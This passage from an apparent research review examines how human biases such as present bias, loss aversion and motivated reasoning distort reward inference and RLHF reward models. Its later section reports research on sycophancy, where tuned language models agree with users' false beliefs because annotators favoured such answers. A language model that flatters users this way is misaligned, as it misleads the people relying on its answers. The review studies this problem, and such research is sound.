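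Forgetting can look like procrastination too. In a field experiment at a dental clinic, Altmann and colleagues found that patients with a fairly tight deadline for arranging a check-up acted earlier and more often than patients with none. They attribute this to limits on memory and attention, so a deadline that works is weak evidence of present bias. The distinction affects what an assistant should do because, according to Ericson (2014), *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination*, better memory makes time-consistent people better off but may harm present-biased people, since expecting to forget later can commit them to acting now. The later version, Ericson (2017), adds that analysts who assume perfect memory will estimate present bias incorrectly.

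The decorator might also be new to the job and not yet know that starting early is better. Her 40 per cent would then be temporary, and her choices would improve as she learned. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the rewards of someone who is still learning. They assume either that the person's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy fades over time or that she settles into a Boltzmann rule. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and prove that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

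### A wish that looks like knowledge

Motivated reasoning raises the same difficulty about beliefs. Suppose a manager gives her team's new product a 75 per cent chance of success, when a neutral person would say 50. If she hasn't looked closely because doing so takes time and effort, her employer could give her clearer sales figures or pay her for accurate forecasts. If she believes in the product because she wants it to succeed, these remedies should help less as long as she wants that. Clear figures would leave her less room to fool herself, but a bonus would help only if it led her to get clearer figures, as it did for the people who counted the dots in Engelmann and colleagues' task. In other work they cite, payments of up to $50 for accuracy did not correct football fans' excessive hopes for their teams.

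Watching how the manager responds to news won't reveal which explanation is right. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) proves that, in a natural model of motivated belief, every person with a motive has a fully Bayesian double who holds identical beliefs after any evidence. Suppose the manager would put the chance of success at 50 per cent without her wish, but the wish triples the odds and raises her estimate to 75. Her double has no wish but has good reasons to start at 75 per cent. When a report arrives that is three times as likely for a product that will fail, both drop to 50 per cent. Their beliefs differ only if the motive changes. If both women instead move to a rival team before the report arrives, the double still puts the chance at 75 per cent, while the manager, if her wish disappears, puts it at 50. A learner that had mistaken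 her wish for knowledge would keep relying on the 75 per cent forecast after she had abandoned it.

Experimenters can vary the motive by changing when people learn of it. A Bayesian's final belief doesn't depend on the order in which she receives information. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used this property to study opinions on American ballot propositions. In one experiment, people learned which party's politicians supported a proposition either before or after reading reasons for and against it. An endorsement from their own party swayed them more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. The order made no difference, so the endorsement may simply have been useful information to them.

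In the other experiment, people were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if they had to defend it than if they had to attack it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Order can affect memory for reasons unrelated to motives, but such a general effect should also have appeared in the party experiment. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may produce more motivated reasoning than partisanship does. For an employer, this suggests asking the manager for her forecast before telling her which product she will have to defend.

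### What each explanation predicts

The table applies the same reasoning to all four biases. For motivated reasoning, raising the stakes means paying people more for accuracy. For the other three, it means multiplying every payoff by the same number.

| Bias and explanation | More time | Higher stakes | Simpler display | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: default set by the wording | Smaller gap | Smaller gap if one option is better | Smaller gap | Little use |
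| Framing: a hint, or no settled preference | Little change | Little change | Removes a hint if it states the missing fact | Fixes the choice made under the first wording |
| Loss aversion: cautious default | Accepts more good bets | Accepts more good bets | Accepts more good bets | Saves judging each bet |
| Loss aversion: dislike of losses | Little change | Refuses more firmly | Little change | A rule to accept may make her worse off |
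| Delay: default of putting things off | More early starts | More early starts | More early starts | More early starts |
| Delay: present bias | No more early starts | Fewer early starts if delay already tempts her | No more early starts | More early starts if she foresees the problem |
| Motivated reasoning: costly evidence | More accurate | More accurate | More accurate | Little change |
| Motivated reasoning: a wish | Little change | Little change unless she gets clearer evidence | Less room for the wish | Helps if she fixes her standard of proof before she has a side |

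Loss aversion is the easiest of the three biases to test, because its two explanations predict opposite responses to higher stakes. Testing framing effects requires both higher stakes and options of clearly unequal value. Both explanations of motivated reasoning predict that a simpler display will reduce it, so a reduction would be little evidence about the cause.

A person can have two of these problems at once, and their effects can cancel. Suppose the decorator starts early 40 per cent of the time by default and has a b of 0.8. On the evening, the later benefit of 10 feels like 8, the same as the cost, so her choice depends only on her default. She starts early 40 per cent of the time even if the stakes double, and however long she has to think. An analyst who saw only these choices might wrongly conclude that she doesn't care either way. Asked a week ahead, with β at 0.49, she would choose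 to start early 59 per cent of the time.

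## Simulations and theorems on learning rewards from biased people

Checking a reward inferred from a real person's behaviour requires already knowing what that person wants. Researchers have therefore mostly simulated people whose rewards and biases they chose, then measured how well a learner recovered the rewards. Most of these studies date from 2019 to 2022. They include versions of present bias, loss aversion and wishful thinking, but not framing effects.

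### A bias the learner knows about

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect choice, using 20 small random decision problems, a five-by-five grid of slippery ice, and a driving task. Some simulated people discounted the future too steeply or planned only a few steps ahead. Others were optimists, who multiplied the probability of each outcome by an exponential of its value, as in Ortega and Braun's formula when applied to beliefs.

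When the learner knew the bias exactly, seven of the eight kinds of bias, at some strength, made rewards easier to infer than perfect choice did. In the driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her reward, but one who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. With four possible rewards, a guess would be right 25 per cent of the time. The learner typically gave the true reward a probability of 50 per cent after watching the short-sighted driver and 25 per cent after watching the far-sighted one.

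If someone always takes the better of two options, an observer can't tell from those choices how strongly she prefers it, because she chooses the same way whether it is better by 1 or by 2. A person who follows the Boltzmann model with β at 1 takes the better option 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 88 per cent in the second, so an observer who knows β can infer the size of the difference from how often she errs.

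Loss aversion was the only tested bias that never helped. Chan and colleagues' version also shrank large gains and losses towards zero, so the extra weight on losses may not be the only reason.

### Short sight that looks like a preference

The same study then had the learner assume Boltzmann noise whatever the true bias. This made its reward estimates worse by far more than any difference between the biases did, both in the random problems and in the driving task. The estimates could even be worse than before the learner saw any behaviour.

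For example, a traveller on an icy grid plans at most four steps ahead. A small reward lies near him at the bottom of the grid, and a larger one lies at the top, too far away for him to consider, so he walks to the bottom. A Boltzmann learner models him as having compared the two. It therefore infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, and an assistant relying on this inference might take him to the smaller reward even when both were close by.

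The learner also becomes very sure of this. With β at 10, the odds against choosing an option that is worse by 3 are e³⁰ to 1, or about ten trillion to one. If the top reward really is better by 3, the learner all but rules out the truth after seeing a single walk to the bottom, though it had considered the truth as likely as any other possibility.

A rough model of the bias prevented much of this damage. In many cases, a learner given the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. The same was true of a learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a short planning horizon.

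### Adjusting β

A designer might keep the Boltzmann model and lower β for people who make more mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tried this on grids of coloured squares. The learner first fitted β to each simulated person's actions under four rewards it already knew, then inferred an unknown reward from five observations.

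The fitted β gave better results than the usual default of 1 for short-sighted people and for people who cared mainly about the best moment of a journey, but not for optimists or pessimists. Even where it helped, a learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better. The best β for short-sighted people was about the same whatever their reward, so a value fitted to one reward worked for another, but for optimists it varied more.

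The decorator from the earlier example shows how a fitted β can mislead. Suppose she is present-biased, with b at 0.7, and the learner is given the fact that one early start costs her 8 and is worth 16 later. She starts early 79 per cent of the time, so the learner fits a β of 0.16. On the ordinary job, she starts early 40 per cent of the time. From those choices and the fitted β, the learner estimates the later benefit at 5.5, which is even further from the true 10 than the earlier estimate of 7. No positive β would have fitted her choices on the ordinary job, because she usually makes the worse choice there.

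Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who are unsure of β to choose a low value. If a person picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1, the Boltzmann model gives that slip a probability of 27 per cent when β is 1 but only 0.7 per cent when β is 5. A learner with too high a β therefore mistakes slips for preferences. The advice is good when observations are few and errors fall in both directions. But the decorator errs in the same direction every month, and with plenty of data a low β exaggerates the preference she seems to have.

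They also tested seven real people, who pursued rewards assigned by the experimenters. Fitting β helped when people had to steer with slippery controls. It made no difference when they only compared two routes, because they made few mistakes in that task. The gain was largest when the learner could choose which kind of help to ask for. Slippery controls mostly add noise, so the experiment was a better test of noisy behaviour than of biased behaviour.

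### A reward and its opposite

If designers can't list every bias, a learner might work out the bias from data along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone is not enough for this. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a short version of the proof. The person observed could be someone who would behave exactly the same way whatever her reward was, so the data cannot rule out any reward.

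Suppose a woman always takes tea and never coffee. Perhaps tea is worth 1 to her, coffee is worth nothing, and she picks the better drink. Or perhaps tea is worth −1 and she always picks the worse one. Both explanations predict tea every morning, but an assistant that believed the second would bring her coffee. The Boltzmann model has the same ambiguity, because reversing the signs of β and of both rewards changes nothing:

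(−β)·[(−rA) − (−rB)] = β·(rA − rB)

Doubling the stakes doubles both sides, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. Extra time to think can't distinguish them either if it doubles the size of β. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help much, since "picks the worst" is about as simple as "picks the best".

To get around the theorem, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption isn't enough on its own, because the tea drinker might pick the worst option in every task. They also need to assume either that she is close to optimal or that the learner is given her rewards for some of the tasks.

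They tested both versions on simulated people walking through 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. A neural network learned to imitate how each person planned. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards. All the simulated people in the table chose with some random noise.

| Simulated person | Learner assumes perfect choice | Learner assumes Boltzmann noise | Learner knows some rewards | Learner assumes near-optimal choice |
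|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Present bias, not foreseen | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Present bias, foreseen | 52% | 75% | 99% | 77% |
| Plans few steps ahead | 78% | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| Overconfident | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% |

Knowing some of the rewards helped the learner most when people had present bias. For these people, assuming near-optimal choice hardly improved on the Boltzmann model. The learner that made this assumption started with a network trained to plan perfectly, then adjusted it to fit each person. When it started with an untrained network instead, its average score across all the simulated people fell from 86 to 3 per cent. Yet it became better at predicting what people would do when the walls moved. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72 per cent of their moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from perfect planning.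 An engineer who judged the two versions by their predictions would therefore have picked the one whose inferred rewards were almost worthless.

Shah and colleagues conclude that a neural network gains less from learning people's bias than it loses by planning only approximately, but their results support this only for simulated people without noise. When those people planned perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98 per cent of the reward, and the network, which was given some known rewards, recovered 87 per cent. When the simulated people had noise and a present bias that they did not foresee, the exact planner, which assumed near-perfect choice, recovered 48 per cent and the network recovered 99 per cent.

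Real people may not satisfy the assumptions. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, as the Berkeley students did with money and work.

### When the model is nearly right

No model of a person will be exactly right, so designers need to know how much harm a small error can do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the harm can be very large. When actions vary continuously, then for any model and any set of observations, there can be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong.

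Suppose someone turns a dial and stops at 0.73. Suppose also that if she had one particular reward, she would be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to stop within a tiny interval around 0.73. If the interval is small enough, this quirk barely changes her overall behaviour. But it makes the observed action overwhelming evidence for that reward, and a learner that doesn't know about the quirk will miss that evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the actions the learner happens to see.

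Under a further condition, they proved that the average error has a limit:

average of (θ̂ − θ)² ≤ (2/c) × average of D(p‖q)

Here θ is the true reward, θ̂ is the inferred one, p gives the person's action probabilities, and q gives those the model predicts given the true reward. D is the divergence used in Woodford's theory, averaged over the situations the person faces. The number c measures how sharply the logarithms of the action probabilities curve as the reward changes. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

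The condition is that these logarithms are strongly concave. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases seem to satisfy this, but present bias need not. The walker who takes a long route to the café to avoid a doughnut shop shows why. If she cared little for doughnuts, she would take the short route past the shop. If they tempted her more, she would take the long route. If she liked them enough to want one even in advance, she would take the short route again to get to the shop.

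Even when the condition holds, the theorem's limit on the error can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the decorator is present-biased, and a Boltzmann learner with β at 0.405 considers values from 4 to 12 for the later benefit. At the true benefit of 10, the model predicts that she will start early 69 per cent of the time, but she does so only 40 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.18 and c is about 0.008, so the theorem allows an error of nearly 7, when the range of possible values is only 8 wide and the actual error is 3.

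In simulations, by contrast, the error in the reward grew at most in proportion to the divergence. Hong and colleagues used a video game about landing a spacecraft and three grids, where simulated people were short-sighted or overconfident about where their steps would take them. They also recorded ten real people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The learner's estimate of the landing site improved as they moved its model of the player from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The players mostly crashed because they misjudged gravity. Practice would probably correct that, so the result may not apply to biases that persist despite practice.

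### Mistakes that people repeat

The Boltzmann model treats each choice as independent, so a person who made a mistake yesterday is no more likely to make the same one today. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead assume that a person picks a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation, and keeps to it. Policies with higher expected reward are exponentially more likely. If a commuter takes the longer of two routes for four days, their model predicts that she will take it on the fifth. The Boltzmann model, given her reward, still predicts that she will take the shorter one.

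They tested both models on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The Boltzmann model had the correct reward but predicted players' moves no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The new model used only data from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes, and did nearly as well as a program trained to imitate other human players.

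Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to later work, but repeated mistakes matter for it. Suppose a learner is deciding whether the commuter's usual route is better or worse for her by 1, and β is 1. If she takes the route on four mornings and each is a separate choice, the odds in favour of "better" are multiplied by 55. If she chose once and then stuck to it, they are multiplied by only 2.7. A Boltzmann learner is built to treat each morning as a separate choice, so it would be much too confident in the second case.

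The new model still doesn't predict which way people will err. Before it has any data on behaviour, it assigns equal probability to two policies with the same expected reward, unless the designer builds in a preference between them. It can learn that the decorator tends to put off her accounts, but it gives no reason to expect that she would plan differently a week ahead.

### Inferring a utility and an information cost together

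*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes how to learn rewards using NIAS and NIAC, economists' tests for information costs. The analyst knows how often a person takes each action in each state, in at least two problems with the same prior, and treats the person's utilities and information costs as unknowns. A computer then searches for values that satisfy both sets of inequalities. The method returns every combination that fits and does not require a β or a particular cost function.

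Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, applied this to about 140,000 videos. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The action was how many comments it had a day later, and whether it had more likes or dislikes. Viewers' behaviour in 10 of 18 video categories fitted some information cost, and the others came close. Only two categories fitted a Shannon cost. The inferred utilities predicted commenting with 83 per cent accuracy.

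This is weak evidence that viewers were saving attention, because they could see the view count next to the video and learning the state took almost no effort. Hoiles and colleagues also conclude that people prefer to comment on popular videos, but more viewers will leave more comments even if nobody has that preference. Their own fitted curve, in which comments equal 0.023 times views to the power 0.88, implies that the comment rate falls as views rise, from about 7.6 comments per thousand views for a video with 10,000 views to 4.4 for one with a million.

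When a person is biased rather than inattentive, this method tends to mistake the bias for a preference. Hoiles and colleagues sorted videos into four "frames" by their titles and thumbnails and fitted separate utilities to each. If a title misled viewers, the fitted utilities could imply that they wanted something different under that title. Caplin and Martin's framing test avoids this by requiring the same utility under both frames. The utilities can likewise represent loss aversion as a dislike of losses, or wishful thinking as a reward for giving the pleasant answer. If the analyst treats the decorator's choices a week ahead and on the evening as separate problems, each can have its own utility, and her reversal no longer appears inconsistent.

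Krishnamurthy warns that the test loses its power to discriminate when both the utility and the cost are unknown. Someone who values every outcome equally and has no information cost passes it whatever she does. Analysts can exclude this case by requiring the inequalities to hold with some margin, but this doesn't exclude every perverse utility. The Americans who misread the mask data fail NIAS if the analyst assumes they wanted the dollar for a right answer. If she leaves their utility open, their answers satisfy NIAS under a utility that rewards wrong answers.

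## Reward models trained on human comparisons

When no program can check whether an answer is good, developers often tune language models on people's judgements. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers, and the developers then tune the language model to write answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes pairwise comparisons and rubrics (written marking schemes) as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers no program can check.

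Training minimises the sum, over all the comparisons, of

−log σ(β(r_chosen − r_rejected))

where r is an answer's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the Boltzmann model for two options, which engineers call the Bradley–Terry model, usually with β set to 1. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect these strengths with some noise. If an annotator picks the answer with the lower score, the formula can only treat the choice as a slip.

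### Three biased labels to one sound label

Suppose a user asks how likely she is to have cancer after the positive mammogram in the Nairobi problem. One answer says 8 per cent, which is right, and the other says 80. Three of four annotators choose the second. If g is the biased answer's score minus the sound answer's, training minimises

−3·log σ(βg) − log σ(−βg)

The minimum is where σ(βg) = 3/4, so

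g = log 3/β ≈ 1.10/β

The biased answer gets the higher reward whatever β is. Its lead is 1.10 when β is 1 and 11 when β is 0.1, so a designer who lowers β to allow for careless annotators widens the gap. Collecting more labels in the same proportion would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Including a default policy in the model could recover the right answer. If annotators would pick 80 per cent nine times in ten before thinking, the default contributes log 9 to the log odds. The rewards must then contribute −log 3, so the sound answer's reward is higher by 1.10/β. But the labels don't reveal the default, so the designer needs another source of information about which way annotators lean.

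In tasks with two possible answers, the majority sometimes chooses the wrong one. About 58 per cent of the Americans who read the invented mask data did so, and a reward model trained on their choices would score the wrong answer 0.32/β higher than the right one.

Tuning can then make a model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. Developers typically maximise expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the untuned model, which is Ortega and Braun's formula with the untuned model as the default policy. If the untuned model gives the two answers equally often, their rewards differ by 1.10, and the penalty is a third of a point of reward per unit of information, the tuned model's odds of giving the biased answer are exp(3 × 1.10), or 27 to 1. It therefore gives that answer 96 per cent of the time, although only three-quarters of the annotators preferred it.

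In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this process for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that when the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log odds of annotators preferring the agreeing answers are positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. This happens if nine in ten of them win 60 per cent of their comparisons with correcting answers and the tenth is so clumsy that it wins only 1 per cent, which gives agreeing answers 54 per cent of wins overall.

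Shapira and colleagues also took many prompts containing a user's mistake and had public reward models score 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When a program generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of answers made it choose agreement more often on these prompts and less often on the others. The scores don't show how much of the gap came from annotators and how much from the reward models' own errors. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour supportive answers or share the user's mistake. If annotators share the mistake, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but this is still a conjecture.

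### A rationality coefficient for each comparison

In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed giving every comparison its own β. A language model acting as a judge estimates D, the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. In their larger experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a D of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gives 0.05.

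In the mammogram example, let βb be the coefficient for the three biased labels and βs the coefficient for the sound one. Training now minimises

−3·log σ(βb·g) − log σ(−βs·g)

This curve has a single minimum, and its slope at g = 0 is (βs − 3βb)/2. The sound answer therefore gets the higher reward only if βs is more than three times βb. With βs = 0.95 and βb = 0.05, its reward is higher by about 2.5. With βs = 1 and βb = 0.5, the biased answer's reward is still higher by about 0.6.

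This β weights labels and no longer measures how noisily annotators choose. In a model of noisy choice, the same β has to apply to both answers, because it determines how likely the annotator is to pick each one. Here β depends on which answer she picked, and with coefficients of 0.95 and 0.05 the supposed probabilities of her two choices add up to 138 per cent. The sign changes because the judge has identified 80 per cent as the biased answer. A judge with the opposite opinion would have increased the biased answer's lead. Shapira and colleagues propose to remedy sycophancy by penalising answers that agree with a false belief, which also requires a detector that can identify those answers.

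Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions meant to elicit known biases. The smaller set, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, including anchoring and base-rate neglect. The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to one sound and one biased answer and made the preference labels themselves, usually favoring the biased answer three times as often as the sound one. Because they used no human annotators, the results don't show how often real annotators choose biased answers.

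The table shows the share of CogBias test questions that Mistral 7B, a small language model, answered correctly after tuning. Before tuning, it answered 42.4 per cent correctly.

| Biased labels per sound label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Varied at random | 49.3% | 83.7% |

When equal numbers of labels favor each answer, a reward model with a fixed β cannot distinguish between the answers, and the tuned model does no better than chance. When labels favor the biased answer three to one, the tuned model almost always gives that answer. Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 do no better than 1, and neither do random values.

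An additional test on BRU shows that the improvement came from varying β with the chosen answer. The tuned model got 54.6 per cent right when β varied this way, compared with 9.9 per cent when β was fixed. When β depended only on how strongly the question invited bias, and so was the same for both answers, the model got 9.4 per cent right. Recognising that a question was difficult or misleading therefore didn't help unless the judge could also tell which answer was biased. The BRU test had only 21 questions, but the difference was large.

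Horter and colleagues also gave the CogBias judge 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its scores for any bias where it tended to rate the less biased answer as more biased. After this correction, it identified the more biased answer in 82 per cent of pairs. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85 per cent of the time, tuning with its scores raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most one point.

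Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's scores and found that the adjustments to β helped more than they harmed, on average, even when the judge was right only 57 per cent of the time. But they did not train new reward models on the noisy scores, and changing the sign requires a threefold difference, not just more help than harm. They compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training on the judge's verdicts alone. When biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one, the judge was right more often than the tuned model, so the constructed labels may have added little in that case.

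The method is easiest to defend when a question has a right answer. A judge can show that 80 per cent is wrong for the mammogram problem, but it cannot similarly show that someone who wants a cautious investment plan is mistaken about how much she minds losses. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

### Choices that annotators don't recognise

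Evidence from human annotators shows that their judgements can be unstable, but seldom shows why. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the worker's choice and asked why they had preferred it. Workers did not object in 91 per cent of these cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

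One worker chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When the answers were swapped, the worker praised the other one as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Other workers gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had retained some trace of it. About 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, but most of them did not object at the time.

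The swap came after the choice, so it would not have changed the label that a reward model learns from. It also does not show that the first choice was biased. A worker who saw little difference between two answers and had nothing to gain by remembering which one she picked could easily miss the swap. This would fit an information cost, but Wu did not vary the reward or the time allowed.

Wu also trained reward models on existing comparisons after reversing some of the labels. With 30 per cent reversed at random, the smaller model still agreed with more than 61 per cent of the held-out labels, although the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers fell by more than half. Random reversals weaken a preference without changing its direction, but a bias shared by most annotators can reverse it. For example, if 75 per cent of labels favoured the sound answer, randomly reversing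 30 per cent of all labels would leave 60 per cent in its favour and cut its lead from 1.10 to 0.41 with β at 1.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found inconsistency in the ratings. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases, though this figure comes from only three pairs of requests.

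The less consistent annotators also rated requests as about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not just symmetrical noise. But people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings. Inattention may explain some of the rest, though the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

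### Beliefs about the system and the strain of the work

Annotators' choices can also depend on what they think a system can do. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short path along a cliff, worth 10 if it arrives and −30 if it falls, or a long safe path worth 4. An annotator who thinks the robot has a 5 per cent chance of falling values the short path at 8 and prefers it. If she thinks the chance is 20 per cent, she values the short path at 2 and prefers the long one. Her values haven't changed, but a reward model that left out her belief would infer that she now dislikes speed.

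In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this with clips from a driving simulator. Some participants first watched the car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All participants then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips that showed only legal driving. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

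The analysis covered 46 people per group and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The crash may also have made people think about danger in general, although their written comments suggest that it lowered their opinion of this car. If beliefs about the car did cause the difference, the annotators were using information sensibly, and the error comes from building the reward model on the assumption that they all expect the same thing.

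Dandekar and colleagues also simulated annotators who misjudged how often a robot would move at random. Training usually gave the best results when the annotators' beliefs were accurate, but not always. When the robot moved at random 10 per cent of the time, labels from annotators who expected no random moves led to an average return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for labels from annotators who expected the correct rate.

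Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress could also shift annotators' choices. An annotator worn down by hours of distressing material might prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. In their illustration, if stress affects 20 per cent of labels and raises the preference for such answers by 15 percentage points, overall preference moves from 50 to 53 per cent, which creates a reward gap of about 0.12 with β at 1. Adding annotators would not remove this shift. Annotators who work in groups under the same conditions might also make correlated errors. In one example, 1,000 annotators provide only as much information as 48 independent ones.

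These numbers are assumptions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that stress changes the choices of people who compare chatbot answers, and rely mainly on reports of strain among content moderators and safety labellers. They show that a small shared shift could remain after averaging, but they don't show that one exists.

### Stakes, time and wording

None of these studies separately varies annotators' stakes, the time they have and the wording of what they judge. A reward model's designer therefore cannot tell whether a rate of three biased labels in four would fall if annotators had more reason to think, or would persist, as many of the errors did in Nairobi. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used datasets lack even the repeated questions and alternative wordings needed to measure inconsistency.

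The closest test of wording is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), which used a driving game. The researchers kept the game's rewards fixed and changed only the question people answered about two clips. They worded it to steer people towards judging either the points earned in a clip or the quality of the driving, which can differ when a car collects a coin but heads away from its goal. The wording had significant effects in some settings but not others. Wording can therefore change people's labels while the rewards stay the same, but the experiment did not test whether more time or higher pay would reduce this effect.

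Research on pay has mostly been about how to get careful work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a company that checks a sample of each annotator's work and pays a bonus if the sample passes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking whether annotators give the same answer when a question is repeated. That check can catch someone who guesses, but an annotator who chose the 80 per cent answer every time would always pass.
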